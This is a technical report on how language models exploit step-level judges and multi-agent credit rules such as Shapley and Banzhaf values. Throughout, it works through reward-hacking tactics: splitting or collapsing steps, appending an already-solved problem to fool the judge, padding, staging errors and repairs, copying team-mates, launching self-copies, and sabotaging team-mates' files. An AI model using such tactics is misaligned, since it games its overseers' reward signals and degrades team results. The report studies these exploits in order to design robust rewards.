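*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of using step scores and finds that a model can exploit them by writing either more steps or fewer. One of the rewards gives 60% of the weight to the judge's verdict on the whole solution and 40% to the fraction of steps the judge marks as correct. If one of four steps is wrong, the second part is worth 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. If the model splits the three correct steps into 39, the second part rises to 0.4 × 39/40 = 0.39. The model learned to break simple operations into many small steps, and this reward gave the worst accuracy of those compared.

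Another reward divides each step's mark by the number of steps. A fully correct solution then earns a total of 1, whether it has one step or ten, which looks neutral. But the training procedure also subtracts the average step reward $\mu$ once for each step. Before rescaling, a correct solution of $K$ steps is therefore worth

$$K\left(\frac{1}{K} - \mu\right) = 1 - K\mu.$$

With $\mu = 0.2$, a one-step solution gets 0.8 and a ten-step solution gets −1. The model responded by putting its entire solution into a single step. Cheng and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they subtracted an average reward for each step.

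Without strict format rules, models also appended an unrelated problem that they had already solved. The judge evaluated the appended problem and gave a perfect score, while accuracy on the actual task fell to almost zero.

Rahman and colleagues got stable training by using only the judge's final verdict, along with strict format rules. This averaged 41.1% on three benchmarks, compared with 38% for training on the known answers. A method that ignores steps whose mark disagrees with the verdict scored 44.0%, but it was especially vulnerable to step splitting without a penalty on the number of steps. The judge marked few steps as incorrect in very long solutions, so the method had almost nothing to filter out.

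Two surveys, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), list adding needless steps and taking too few among the known ways to exploit a reward.

The table applies five of these rules to one invented solution. The judge scores its three steps at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, and the model then adds ten filler steps that score 0.9 each.

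| Rule | Three steps | With ten filler steps | What still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.2 | 11.2 | Any step that scores above zero |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.86 | Splitting or repeating steps that score well |
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.4 | Leaving out steps that might score badly |
| Clip with $\eta = 0.8$ | −0.4 | −0.4 | Leaving out steps that might score below 0.8 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | Steps that the judge likes, whether or not they help |

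### Remedies outside the formula

Another approach is to tell the judge to look for repetition. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learns to write critiques and earns a reward when they resemble human ones. The first version of the reward used recall, the share of the human critiques that the model's critiques cover. The model wrote too many critiques, since an extra critique can never lower recall. The next version used the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's critiques that match a human one. Late in training, the model began repeating the same critique. Repeating a critique that matches can raise precision. If one of two critiques matches, precision is 0.5, but nine copies of the matching critique and one that doesn't match give 0.9. The fix was to instruct the judge to check for repeated arguments first.

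A penalty for repetition is also simple, but its effect depends on the details. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) notes that models often repeat early steps that are known to earn partial credit. Its judge flags circular reasoning, and a flagged solution loses 0.3 unless it reaches the exact answer. The deduction is fixed, so looping again after the first time doesn't increase it. The final reward also can't fall below zero, so a solution worth 0.2 loses only 0.2, and one worth nothing loses nothing.

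Training can also stop using the judge before the model learns to exploit it. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent was rewarded for good working habits, such as inspecting the footage, as well as for its final result. After update 30, the habit reward kept rising while the result reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before producing a final edit. Reducing the weight of the habit reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for training on results alone. The scores were nearly the same, so the early habit reward mainly changed how the agent worked, leading it to reason at greater length and reflect more often.

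### Padding when the agent's share is fixed

In Yang and colleagues' framework, the judge's labels only divide an agent's Shapley share $\phi$ among its messages, which should make it safer than a simple sum. They state that the rewards for those messages always add up to $\phi$, in which case padding could not increase an agent's total. But under the November 2025 formula, −1 labels break this equality, and padding can recover the missing credit. The following calculations, which are not from their paper, show what padding earns under each version of the formula.

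If $P$ of an agent's messages have the label +1 and $M$ have the label −1, its total under the 2025 formula is

$$\phi\,\frac{P - M}{P + M}.$$

An agent with share $\phi$ receives a total reward of $0.8\phi$ if nine of its messages are labeled +1 and one is labeled −1. Suppose the Database agent has a share of 0.4 and has written one bad query and one good one, so that their rewards cancel out. If it sends eight more messages that the judge labels +1, its total rises from 0 to 0.32, even if none of them affects the team score. The penalty on the bad query also shrinks, from −0.2 to −0.04.

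Padding can't raise the total above $\phi$ when the share is positive, so an agent with no −1 labels gains nothing from it. A judge that recognises a message as redundant should label it 0, which leaves the total unchanged. The agent therefore needs padding that looks like progress, such as one query split into nine small ones that each do part of the job. Rahman and colleagues observed this kind of step splitting.

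The problem is worse when an agent's share is negative. Under the 2025 definition, a message that works against the agent's harmful influence gets −1. Suppose an agent with a share of −0.2 sends one harmful message (+1) and three harmless ones that the judge considers corrective (−1 each). Its total is −0.2 × (1 − 3)/4 = +0.1, so it earns a reward even though it left the team worse off.

In the current version, an agent's message credits add up to its share, because the labels determine weights that sum to 1 and the share is divided according to those weights. For an agent with share $\phi$ and $k$ messages, a neutral message gets about the average, $\phi/k$. Padding therefore no longer increases the agent's total, but the added messages still receive credit. Suppose the Database agent has a share of 0.4 and two useful queries, worth 0.2 each. If it adds eight neutral messages, its total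 stays at 0.4, but each neutral message gets about 0.04, so together they receive most of the agent's credit.

Whether the agent learns to pad now depends on how training uses the rewards. If training adds each message's own reward to all later ones, the first message has a return of 0.4 with or without padding, so the agent has no reason to start padding and hardly any reason to stop. If training uses only each message's own reward, with no baseline, a neutral message gets +0.04 and becomes more likely. With a fixed baseline of 0.1, the same message gets −0.06 and becomes less likely, but useful queries in runs that need many messages can also fall below the baseline and be discouraged.

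Padding can also reduce the penalty on a harmful message. If an agent with a share of −0.2 sends only one message, and it is harmful, that message gets the full −0.2. If the agent also sends nine neutral messages, most of the penalty goes to them. The harmful message may get more than a tenth of the penalty, but still much less than all of it.

### Paying for repairs

A credit rule that gave nothing for repairs would teach agents to leave mistakes alone. But if the rule rewards repairs without penalizing errors, an agent can earn credit by causing an error and then fixing it.

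Staged repairs also raise an agent's total because the scores are summed. Suppose the Database agent could write the right query at once and score 0.9. If it filters on the wrong date column first, the judge gives that query 0.1 and the corrected one 0.9, for a total of 1.0. A second round of error and repair adds another 1.0. The agent gains from each round as long as the reward for the repair is larger than the penalty for the error. When scores range from 0 to 1, an error never lowers the total.

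Dividing a fixed share largely prevents this gaming. Under the first formula of Yang and colleagues, one error (−1) and one repair (+1) total 0, while a single good query earns the full $\phi$. Under the current formula, the total is $\phi$ in both cases.

Failed runs are more vulnerable to gaming because there is no positive score to divide. In the framework of Yang and colleagues, a judge reviews the messages after the first error and gives 1 to those that steer the run back towards success and 0 to those that go along with the failure. If an implementation added up these labels as rewards, an agent could alternate between new errors and repairs, getting 1 for each repair and no penalty for the new errors. The paper proposes preference pairs for this part, so the problem would come from a careless implementation, not from the framework itself.

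### Paying for changes in the chance of success

Potential-based shaping charges errors and rewards repairs on the same scale. A potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state of the trace, for example the estimated chance that the team will succeed from there. A message that moves the trace from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ then receives

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

in addition to any reward it already had. Take $\gamma = 1$ and a run in which the estimate is 0.6, falls to 0.2 after an error and returns to 0.6 after a repair. The error gets −0.4 and the repair +0.4, so the detour earns nothing, however often the agent repeats it. A duplicate that leaves the estimate at 0.6 gets 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the duplicate costs a little, since 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.006.

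Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that this kind of addition does not change which policies are best, because the estimates in the middle cancel. If the potential is 0 once a run has ended, and every run starts at 0.6, the additions sum to −0.6 whatever happens in between. A successful run then totals 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and a failed one 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. Poor estimates from the judge can slow learning, but they can't make a worse policy the best one.

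Gao and colleagues' Delta also uses differences, but it subtracts in the opposite order, which removes this guarantee. Under Delta, each step's return is its own score plus the reward for the final answer. If two possible steps lead to the right answer equally often, the one the judge scores higher gets more credit, even if it is filler. Under shaping, a step's return is the final result minus the estimate from before the step. The agent's choice of step can't change that estimate, so the judge's scores for the possible steps don't affect which one gets more credit.

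The theorem also needs the true reward to remain part of the total. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, use shaping to build a judge for training without checked answers. Their judge estimates $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ ruins a solution that was sound until then. The probability that the solution is still sound after $t$ steps is

$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\big(1 - h(k)\big).$$

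With $\log S(t)$ as the potential, each step earns $\log(1 - h(t))$. A step with a 10% risk of ruining the solution earns $\log 0.9 \approx -0.105$, and a harmless repeat earns about 0. No step can earn a positive reward, so neither padding nor staged repairs can add to the total. But real repairs earn nothing either, which is a serious drawback for a team whose agents depend on correcting each other. Over a solution of $T$ steps, the rewards add up to $\log S(T)$, the log of the judge's own estimate of the probability that the solution is right. Without a checked answer, there is no true reward for the theorem to preserve, and a model can still gain by fooling the judge about the whole solution.

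### When negative credits disappear

Shaping stops working if the implementation removes negative credits, which a developer might do so that agents don't avoid difficult steps. The error in the example then gets 0 and the repair still gets +0.4, so five rounds add up to 2.0, twice the highest possible team score. Ng, Harada and Russell describe a similar failure in which a learner on a simulated bicycle received a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away from it, and learned to ride in circles.

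A limit that treats gains and losses alike can fail too, because an agent can come out ahead by causing one large loss and reversing it in several small steps. Suppose training caps every credit at 0.3 in either direction. An error that lowers the estimate from 0.6 to 0.2 loses the agent only 0.3 in credit. If the agent then repairs the error in two messages that each raise the estimate by 0.2, it earns 0.4 and ends up 0.1 ahead.

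### When one agent errs and another repairs

In a team, the −0.4 and the +0.4 can also go to different agents. Suppose the Database agent names a column ambiguously, and the judge does not notice, so the estimate stays at 0.6. The Analyst misreads the column, and the estimate falls to 0.2. The Database agent then explains what the column means, and the estimate returns to 0.6. If each agent is scored only on the changes its own messages cause, the Analyst ends with −0.4 and the Database agent gets +0.4 for clearing up confusion it created. The team's total is still 0, so checking it would not expose the problem.

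Overconfidence works in a similar way. If the Planner adds a firm but empty assurance that raises the judge's estimate from 0.6 to 0.8, it gets +0.2. When the run ends and the true score replaces the estimate, whoever wrote the last message, usually the Analyst, receives the correction.

Better estimates remove part of the incentive to stage repairs. A judge that rates the trace as it stands lowers its estimate to 0.2 after the Analyst's mistake. But if the Database agent always fixes such mistakes, the team's real chance of success hardly changes. An estimate based on letting the same team continue the run, as the re-runs in C3 do, would stay near 0.6, so the repair would earn almost no credit. The Analyst would also lose almost no credit for the mistake, so it would have little reason to read more carefully.

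Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem to several agents in 2011, proving that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of the underlying game unchanged. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Their result requires each agent's account to include every change in the potential, even those that other agents cause. The Database agent's account then contains 0 for the ambiguous name, −0.4 for the Analyst's mistake and +0.4 for the explanation. These sum to 0, so the staged repair earns nothing.

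Full accounts, however, bring back the incentive to free-ride. If every agent receives the team score and all the changes in the same potential, each agent's total is the shared team score minus a constant, the starting estimate. The estimates can still reduce the noise in the update for a single message. Keeping only an agent's own changes in its account restores individual credit, but it also gives up the theorem's protection and lets one agent gain from another's mistakes.

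## Copying and extra identities when credit measures contribution

Padding earns credit when a judge likes a message that the team didn't need. Credit based on marginal contribution should remove this problem, so Yang and colleagues expect duplicated work to earn almost nothing. But in the joining orders where the copier comes first, it has nobody to copy, so its contribution depends on what it can do alone.

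The calculations for agent teams below are original to this report, and the theorems and data-market results come from the papers named. Most of the calculations use the two solvers, A and B, each of which can earn the full score of 1 alone.

### Copying a team-mate's answer

Suppose first that only A can solve the task, and B repeats A's answer. The team scores 1 whenever A takes part and 0 when neither does. The shares therefore depend on $v(\{B\})$, the score when only B takes part.

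In a re-run without A, B has nothing to copy, so $v(\{B\}) = 0$. B adds nothing in either joining order, so the Shapley shares are 1 for A and 0 for B, and the claim holds. Masking instead deletes A's messages but keeps B's recorded copy, so $v(\{B\}) = 1$. The two agents then look interchangeable, so each gets 1/2.

Yang and colleagues' procedure mostly avoids this problem because it re-runs the team. However, they list "masked propagation" as one option for what a missing agent outputs, without defining it. If an implementation keeps B's old text under this option, it rewards copying. A re-run can also fail if it doesn't clear away everything A produced. If A saved its answer to a file that is still there, B can copy it and still get its credit of 1/2.

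Leave-one-out credit gives B nothing with either masking or a re-run, since the team still has A's answer when B is missing. With masking, B's copying also removes all of A's credit, because the copy is enough for the full score without A's message. With a re-run, A keeps its full credit of 1.

### When the copier could have done the work

Since team-mates are often the same model, B usually has some chance $p$ of solving the task without A. In a successful run where B copied A, the shares based on re-runs are

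$$\phi_B = \frac{p}{2}, \qquad \phi_A = 1 - \frac{p}{2}.$$

If B would always have succeeded, each agent gets 1/2, even though B's work added nothing to this run. So the claim that a copier gets near-zero credit is false when the copier is capable.

A training signal should depend on what an agent did in the run, but B's half, $p/2$, depends on what B could have done. There is still a reasonable argument for an equal split when people are paid for data they own. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) considers two sellers with identical data. Leave-one-out credit gives both of them zero, even if the data is very valuable, and the paper rejects it for that reason. The Shapley value splits the payment equally, which seems fair to the sellers.

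B's half also has less effect on training than its size suggests. In the re-run without A, B writes a new message, so $p$ doesn't depend on what B wrote in the original run. B gets the same $p/2$ whether it copied A, solved the task again or wrote "agreed". A reward that doesn't depend on the message leaves the average weight update unchanged, which is also why CCPO can subtract the solo score. B's message can affect its credit only by changing the full team's score, and B's Shapley value changes by half as much as that score.

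With masking, B's own message determines $v(\{B\})$, so B can do better by copying A. Suppose A is right 80% of the time and B 50% of the time, independently, and the team submits the right answer whenever either solver has it. If B copies A, the team is right only when A is. The table gives averages over many runs, including failed ones.

| | B solves the task itself | B copies A |
|---|---|---|
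| Team score | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B's Shapley credit with masking | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| B's Shapley credit with re-runs | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| B's leave-one-out credit | 0.10 | 0 |

With masking, B gets a third more credit by copying, even though the team does worse. With re-runs, copying lowers B's credit by 0.05. Weak agents have the strongest incentive to copy. With these numbers, copying raises B's credit under masking only if B's own success rate is below two thirds.

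### One agent under several names

Replication is harder to prevent, because the copies can do the work. In the basic example, from Agarwal and colleagues, two sellers with identical data get 1/2 each under the Shapley value. If one lists its data a second time, there are three identical items worth 1/3 each, and that seller collects 2/3, even though the data is no more useful to the buyer.

The same happens if solver A launches copies of itself and collects their credit. A solver adds to the score only if it joins first. Each of the $n$ names is equally likely to join first, so each gets a Shapley value of $1/n$. The Banzhaf value averages over subsets of the other agents instead of joining orders. Only one of the $2^{n-1}$ subsets is empty, so each name gets $1/2^{n-1}$.

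| Copies of A | A's Shapley total | B's Shapley value | A's Banzhaf total | B's Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/16 |

Under the Banzhaf value, A gains no credit from the first copy and loses credit from the second onwards. B still loses credit with every copy, which matters if an agent benefits from a rival's losses.

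Han, Tople and colleagues (2020), in *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation with Applications in Machine Learning Marketplaces*, show how far this generalises. They assume the game is submodular, meaning that an agent adds less to a larger team than to a smaller one within it. They also assume a copy of an agent adds nothing to a team that already contains another copy of that agent.

Let $z_i(c)$ be agent $i$'s average marginal contribution to sub-teams of $c$ other agents. The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out credit are all weighted sums of these averages. After $k$ copies, the agent's total is

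$$\phi_i^{\text{tot}}(k) = \sum_{c=0}^{n-1} \alpha_c^k\, z_i(c),$$

where $n$ is the original number of agents. The contributions $z_i(c)$ stay the same, and only the weights $\alpha_c^k$ change with the number of copies. The Shapley weights always add up to 1, but copying moves weight towards small sub-teams. In a submodular game, those are the sub-teams to which the agent adds most, so its total never falls. With more and more copies, it approaches $v(\{i\})$, the score the agent would get alone. The first copy brings the largest gain.

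For the Banzhaf value, $k$ copies multiply every weight by $(k+1)/2^k$, which is 1 for one copy, 3/4 for two and 1/2 for three. The total approaches zero as $k$ grows. Leave-one-out credit falls to zero with the first copy. The formula also implies that copying shrinks penalties, though this isn't among the paper's results. An agent with a Banzhaf value of −0.2 can reduce its penalty to −0.1 by launching three copies, provided the copies do no additional harm.

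Han and colleagues also give a test for any rule of this kind. In submodular games, a rule is robust to replication exactly when, for every number of copies $k$ and every size $p$,

$$\sum_{c=0}^{p} \alpha_c^0 \;\geq\; \sum_{c=0}^{p} \alpha_c^k.$$

For every $p$, copying must not increase the combined weight on sub-teams of up to $p$ agents. The Shapley value fails this condition in the two-solver team because one copy raises the weight on the empty sub-team from 1/2 to 2/3. The Banzhaf weight stays at 1/2 with one copy and falls to 3/8 with two.

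They use the test to construct a Robust Shapley value, which reduces the weights on small sub-teams. In the two-solver example, it gives A 1/2 without copies, and gives A and its copies a combined 1/3 with one copy and 1/4 with two. Using it doesn't require knowing which names are copies.

Their experiments used markets for training data, in which the team score was the accuracy of a model trained on the sellers' combined data. The tasks were predicting forest cover from measurements such as elevation and slope, and classifying images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The forest market had five honest sellers, the CIFAR-100 market had four, and the Tiny ImageNet market had three. Each market also had one seller that listed its data repeatedly. In the forest task, each honest seller held 1,000 examples.

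The assumptions held approximately, since average contributions fell as sub-teams grew and copies added almost nothing to large sub-teams. Under the Shapley value, the copying seller's share rose in every setting, while Han and colleagues report that the Banzhaf and Robust Shapley values resisted the attack. They plotted each total as a percentage of all payments, which they say preserves the trend. Percentages would not preserve it in the two-solver team, where one copy leaves A's Banzhaf total at 1/2 but raises its percentage from 50% to 67%. The theorem is therefore better evidence than the plots that the Banzhaf value resists copying.

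### Exact payout or robustness

Any credit rule has this problem if, like the Shapley value, it gives interchangeable names equal credit and its credits always add up to the team score. With only A and B, such a rule must give each 1/2. When A adds a copy, three interchangeable names share the same score of 1, so each gets 1/3 and A receives 2/3 in total.

Burnat and Davidson (2026) prove a related result in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*. A rule that pays every reported name its exact Shapley value can't also stop a data provider from gaining by using several names. They note that equal treatment and resistance to copying are compatible on their own, and the conflict comes from the exact payout.

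A rule could instead give up equal treatment and credit only the first solver to finish. This keeps the total credit exact and gives later copies nothing, but it makes solvers race and also gives nothing to a solver that confirms the answer a second later.

Banzhaf values do not always add up to the team's score. The data-analysis team from earlier scores 1 with all three agents, 0.4 without the Planner, and 0 if either of the other two is missing. The Planner's Banzhaf value is 0.15 and the other two agents get 0.35 each, for a total of 0.85. The total can also exceed the score. If any two of three agents are enough for a score of 1, each gets 1/2 and the total is 1.5.

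This matters less in training than in a market, because a market has to distribute the money it collects, while a weight update doesn't need the rewards to add up to any particular total. But Yang and colleagues' guarantee that all message rewards add up to the team score no longer holds, and honest agents who duplicate each other's work earn very little. Five interchangeable solvers get 1/16 each, or 5/16 together. Noise from other parts of the training may drown out rewards this small.

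Sampling makes the noise worse. With 64 sampled sub-teams, Han and colleagues' own estimation method had an average relative error of 0.06 for the Shapley value and 0.31 for the Banzhaf value on the forest task, and 0.12 and 0.42 on Tiny ImageNet.

Rescaling the Banzhaf values so that they add up to the score does not solve the problem. After one copy, A holds 1/2 of a total of 3/4, which rescales to 2/3, the same as its Shapley total. With two copies, it holds 3/8 of 4/8, which rescales to 3/4. Burnat and Davidson warn that rescaling can turn a loss from extra names into a gain, so they label raw and rescaled values separately.

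### Copies of needed work, and pieces of it

The two-solver team is a bad case for the Shapley value because either agent can replace the other. Many agent teams are built the other way, with roles that depend on each other. Han and colleagues' formula for a single copy shows the difference. Grouped by the size of the sub-team, the change in the agent's Shapley total is

$$\Delta\phi_i = \frac{1}{n(n+1)}\sum_{c=0}^{n-1}(n - 1 - 2c)\, z_i(c).$$

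The factor $n - 1 - 2c$ is positive for small sub-teams and negative for large ones. Copying therefore raises the credit of agents that contribute mostly to small teams, and lowers it for agents whose work is only useful alongside everyone else's.

In the data-analysis team, no agent can score anything alone. Adding a second Planner lowers the Planners' total credit from 0.2 to 0.1, and adding a second Database agent lowers that role's total from 0.4 to about 0.23. Yang and colleagues' claim therefore holds for replication in teams like their example, but it fails when agents can substitute for each other, such as when several solvers attempt the same problem.

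But roles that depend on each other invite a different trick. An agent whose work the team needs can divide that work among several names, all of which the team then needs. Burnat and Davidson give the simplest case. Two providers are both necessary for a score of 1 and get 1/2 each. One of them splits its data into two parts, and the data is useful only if both parts and the other provider's data are present. Now there are three necessary names with 1/3 each, and the provider that split its data collects 2/3. In general, if one of $n$ necessary agents splits into $k$ necessary parts, its Shapley total grows by a factor of

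$$\frac{nk}{n + k - 1}.$$

The Database agent could gain credit by having one sub-agent write the query and another run it. Its total would rise from 0.4 to about 0.57, while the Planner's share would fall from 0.2 to 0.15 and the Analyst's from 0.4 to about 0.28, even though the team's work is the same. This also affects honest designers, because describing one role in two prompts instead of one gives that role more credit.

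The raw Banzhaf value again does not reward splitting. In Burnat and Davidson's example, the provider's total stays at 1/2 with two parts and falls to 3/8 with three. The Database agent's total would stay at 0.35.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this kind of splitting a shell company attack in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*. They found that existing ways of valuing whole groups of data points reward it, and proposed a group value that doesn't. According to Burnat and Davidson, this protects against splitting up a fixed dataset, but not against adding copies or altered versions.

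### How an agent gets more names

Anyone can open a second account in a data market, but an agent in a team may not be able to. If the developer fixes the list of agents before training, agents can't replicate themselves, although they can still copy a team-mate.

Agents that can launch sub-agents can copy themselves, but whether training rewards this depends on whether the launching message receives the sub-agents' credit. Suppose solvers A and B each have a Shapley value of 1/2, and A then launches a copy of itself, so that all three have a value of 1/3. If the launching message receives only A's own credit, launching lowers that credit from 1/2 to 1/3, and A learns not to do it. If training also adds the copy's credit to that message, the total is 2/3, and A learns to launch more copies. A developer who wants agents to delegate well has a good reason to add the sub-agents' credit, because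 otherwise useful delegation can lower an agent's credit.

The effect of copying also depends on which agents share weights. Suppose A and its copy use one set of weights and B uses another. The copy then moves 1/6 of the score from B's weight updates to A's. If one model plays all three parts, its total score is 1 with or without the copy, so it gains nothing overall. The copy can still change what the model learns, because more of the credit goes to messages written under A's instructions.

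Yang and colleagues treat each role as a separate agent, even when all the roles are the same model under different prompts. This is sensible if the aim is to tell good planning from good querying, but it makes the credit depend on the number of prompts, which may be arbitrary. Treating all roles with shared weights as one agent would remove that effect, but a team built on a single model would then have only one agent, which would receive the whole team score as its credit.

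A charge for each extra name limits replication. In the two-solver team, A gains 1/6 from its first copy, 1/12 from the second and 1/20 from the third. With a charge of 0.1 per copy, A would still launch the first but not the second. Burnat and Davidson derive a similar stopping point for splits. The charge also applies to useful sub-agents, so a charge high enough to stop the first copy would discourage some delegation that helps the team.

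### Grouping copies before dividing the credit

Other remedies try to find the copies or change their value. One from the data-market literature reduces payments for similar items. Agarwal and colleagues define a market as robust to replication if a seller's total earnings, including those from copies, are at most what it would have earned without the copies, plus a small tolerance. According to Han and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues rely on a measure of similarity to achieve this.

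A simple version of the idea would halve an item's Shapley value once for each other identical item. The two solvers would then get 1/4 each. If A adds a copy, each of the three names gets 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and A's total falls to 1/6. This removes the incentive to copy, but B's credit also falls, from 1/4 to 1/12, although B did nothing wrong.

Han and colleagues object that similarity measures can miss slightly altered copies, and that many applications have no good measure. The objection is serious for language-model agents, which can paraphrase very easily. Rules like the Banzhaf value don't need to recognise the copies. If each altered copy adds at most $\epsilon$ to a team that already has another one, and is otherwise worth the same as an exact copy, altering $k+1$ copies gains at most $(k+1)\epsilon$ over exact ones. For example, three paraphrases that each add at most 0.01 could gain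 at most 0.03 more than three exact copies.

Another option is to change how the market values a set of items. Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019), in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, tested this with two sellers of handwritten digits. One had zeros and eights, and the other had twos and eights and listed its data up to five times. When accuracy determined the value, the copying seller's combined Shapley value rose with each copy and the honest seller's fell. With their modified value function, the two totals were equal.

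*Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (2023) changes how a market handles missing features when it values a subset of the features in a regression. The choice of method resembles the one between masking and re-runs. The usual method lets the remaining features carry information about a missing feature through their correlation with it, so a copy can stand in for its original, much as B's recorded answer stands in for A's under masking. The paper uses an alternative that breaks this link, and proves that, with its regression model, replication then leaves a seller's Shapley-based reward unchanged. It cites Han and colleagues for the weaker property of the Banzhaf value, under which replication can't increase the reward but may reduce it.

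Burnat and Davidson instead group similar items and treat each group as one player. The rule calculates each group's credit, and a second rule divides that credit among the group's members. If A and its copies form one group, that group and B get 1/2 each, however many copies A adds. This avoids the conflict between exact payout and robustness because the copies are no longer separate players.

They tested the idea in a simulated market with eight data providers. They divided what an attacker collected by what it would have earned honestly, so a ratio of 1 means the attack made no difference. The averages come from 50 random seeds.

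| Attack | Shapley value | Shapley value with groups based on similarity | Shapley value with groups based on true ownership | Raw Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies under several names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| One dataset divided among three names | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Measuring similarity stops copying but not splitting, since the parts of a divided dataset needn't resemble each other. Stopping both requires knowing the true owner. The operator of a data market rarely knows this, but a developer training a team of agents usually does. The training system tracks which weights wrote each message and can record which agent launched each sub-agent. Grouping sub-agents with the agent that launched them therefore addresses both copying and splitting without a similarity measure.

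Ownership doesn't help when B copies A, because the two are separate agents. Grouping their answers by similarity gives the group a value of 1, and dividing it equally gives each agent 1/2, the same credit as under masking. The order of messages in the trace can help, since B can't have copied an answer that A hadn't yet written. But if A wrote first, the order doesn't show whether B copied A or reached the same answer independently. Burnat and Davidson mention a version of the Shapley value that accounts for order, and warn that it doesn't verify the reported order.

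Equal division also lets an agent gain from extra names again. If a group contains one name of A's and one of B's, and A adds another, A's share of the group's credit rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Grouping can therefore do harm when it puts unrelated agents together. When Burnat and Davidson introduced false merges at a rate of 40% and divided the credit equally, the attacker's gain reached 2.46, higher than with no grouping. Dividing the credit according to the number of distinct items each member contributed cut the effect by more than half in their tests.

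The threshold for calling two items similar is hard to choose. The defence worked at a cosine similarity of 0.90 or higher for images from CIFAR-10, but at 0.90 or lower for news texts. Burnat and Davidson made near-copies of the news texts by adding small random changes to each text's numerical representation. These copies were only about 0.92 similar to the originals, so a stricter threshold missed them. An agent that rewrites a team-mate's argument in its own words could produce a much less similar copy, while two agents that independently give the same short answer would look identical.

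## Sabotage of team-mates

Besides copying to make its own work look more valuable, an agent can gain by making its team-mates look worse. Yang and colleagues argue that such sabotage can't benefit an agent, because it leaves less credit to divide.

That argument works if each agent gets a fixed fraction of the team score. An agent with a fixed half earns 0.5 when the team scores 1, and 0.4 when sabotage cuts the score to 0.8. But an agent's Shapley share also depends on how well the others do without it, and sabotage can lower that too.

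### A larger share of a smaller total

For two agents who score 0 when neither takes part, A's Shapley value is

$$\phi_A = \frac{v(A) + v(AB) - v(B)}{2}.$$

B's solo score, $v(B)$, is subtracted in A's credit. As long as A's own solo score stays the same, A therefore gains from any act that lowers $v(B)$ by more than it lowers $v(AB)$. This calculation and the others for agent teams in this section are original to this report and do not come from Yang and colleagues.

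In the two-solver example with all three values at 1, A could overwrite part of a data file that both solvers use and keep a good copy for itself. B's confused messages would then sometimes spoil the final answer, so the pair would score 0.8. The effect on A's credit depends on whether the file is still damaged when the training procedure runs B without A.

| | $v(A)$ | $v(B)$ | $v(AB)$ | Shapley: A | Shapley: B | Leave-one-out: A | Leave-one-out: B |
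|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sabotage, damage persists | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Sabotage, re-run removes the damage | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

If the damage persists, A gets 0.9, which is more than the whole team scored, and B gets a penalty for being the victim. The total shrinks, as Yang and colleagues expect, but A's share nearly doubles. If the re-run removes the damage, A loses credit under both rules and their conclusion holds.

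The two cases also differ in how strongly they change the weights. Suppose A sabotages half of its attempts at a task, and training subtracts the average Shapley share. With persistent damage, the average is 0.7, so a sabotaged attempt gets +0.2. With a clean re-run, the average is 0.45, so a sabotaged attempt gets only −0.05. Sabotage can still raise A's share when the reset usually works. If the damage survives in a fraction $q$ of the re-runs, A's expected share from sabotage is $(0.8 + q)/2$, which exceeds 0.5 when $q$ exceeds 0.2.

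Sabotage doesn't always lower the team score. If A quietly supplies the right numbers whenever the damaged file would cause a mistake, the pair still scores 1. With persistent damage, A's share is 1 and B's is 0. Yang and colleagues' argument doesn't apply here because the total hasn't shrunk.

In a larger team, let $L(S)$ be the amount by which A's act lowers the score of sub-team $S$. A's credit changes by

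$$\Delta\phi_A = \sum_{S \not\ni A} w_S\,\big[L(S) - L(S \cup \{A\})\big],$$

where $w_S$ is the weight that the credit rule gives to $S$. A gains if its act, on this weighted average, does more damage to teams without A than to teams with A. The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out credit all have this form and differ only in their weights. The Banzhaf value therefore has no special protection against sabotage, although it resists copying. For two agents it equals the Shapley value, so A still goes from 0.5 to 0.9.

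### Whether the judge can catch it

In the framework of Yang and colleagues, the judge's labels can move credit away from the damaging message but can't change A's total of 0.9. Suppose A sends ten messages, and the judge labels the sabotage −1 and the other nine +1. At the strongest setting of the current formula, the sabotage gets −0.72 and each of the other messages gets 0.18. If training uses only each message's own reward, A learns to stop sabotaging.

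This depends on whether the judge recognises the sabotage and on which of the framework's two readings of the labels it uses. If +1 means that a message advances the agent's own marginal contribution, successful sabotage earns +1, and the damaging message gets at least an average share of A's credit. A judge that checks only whether a message fits the agent's role gives a better result here.

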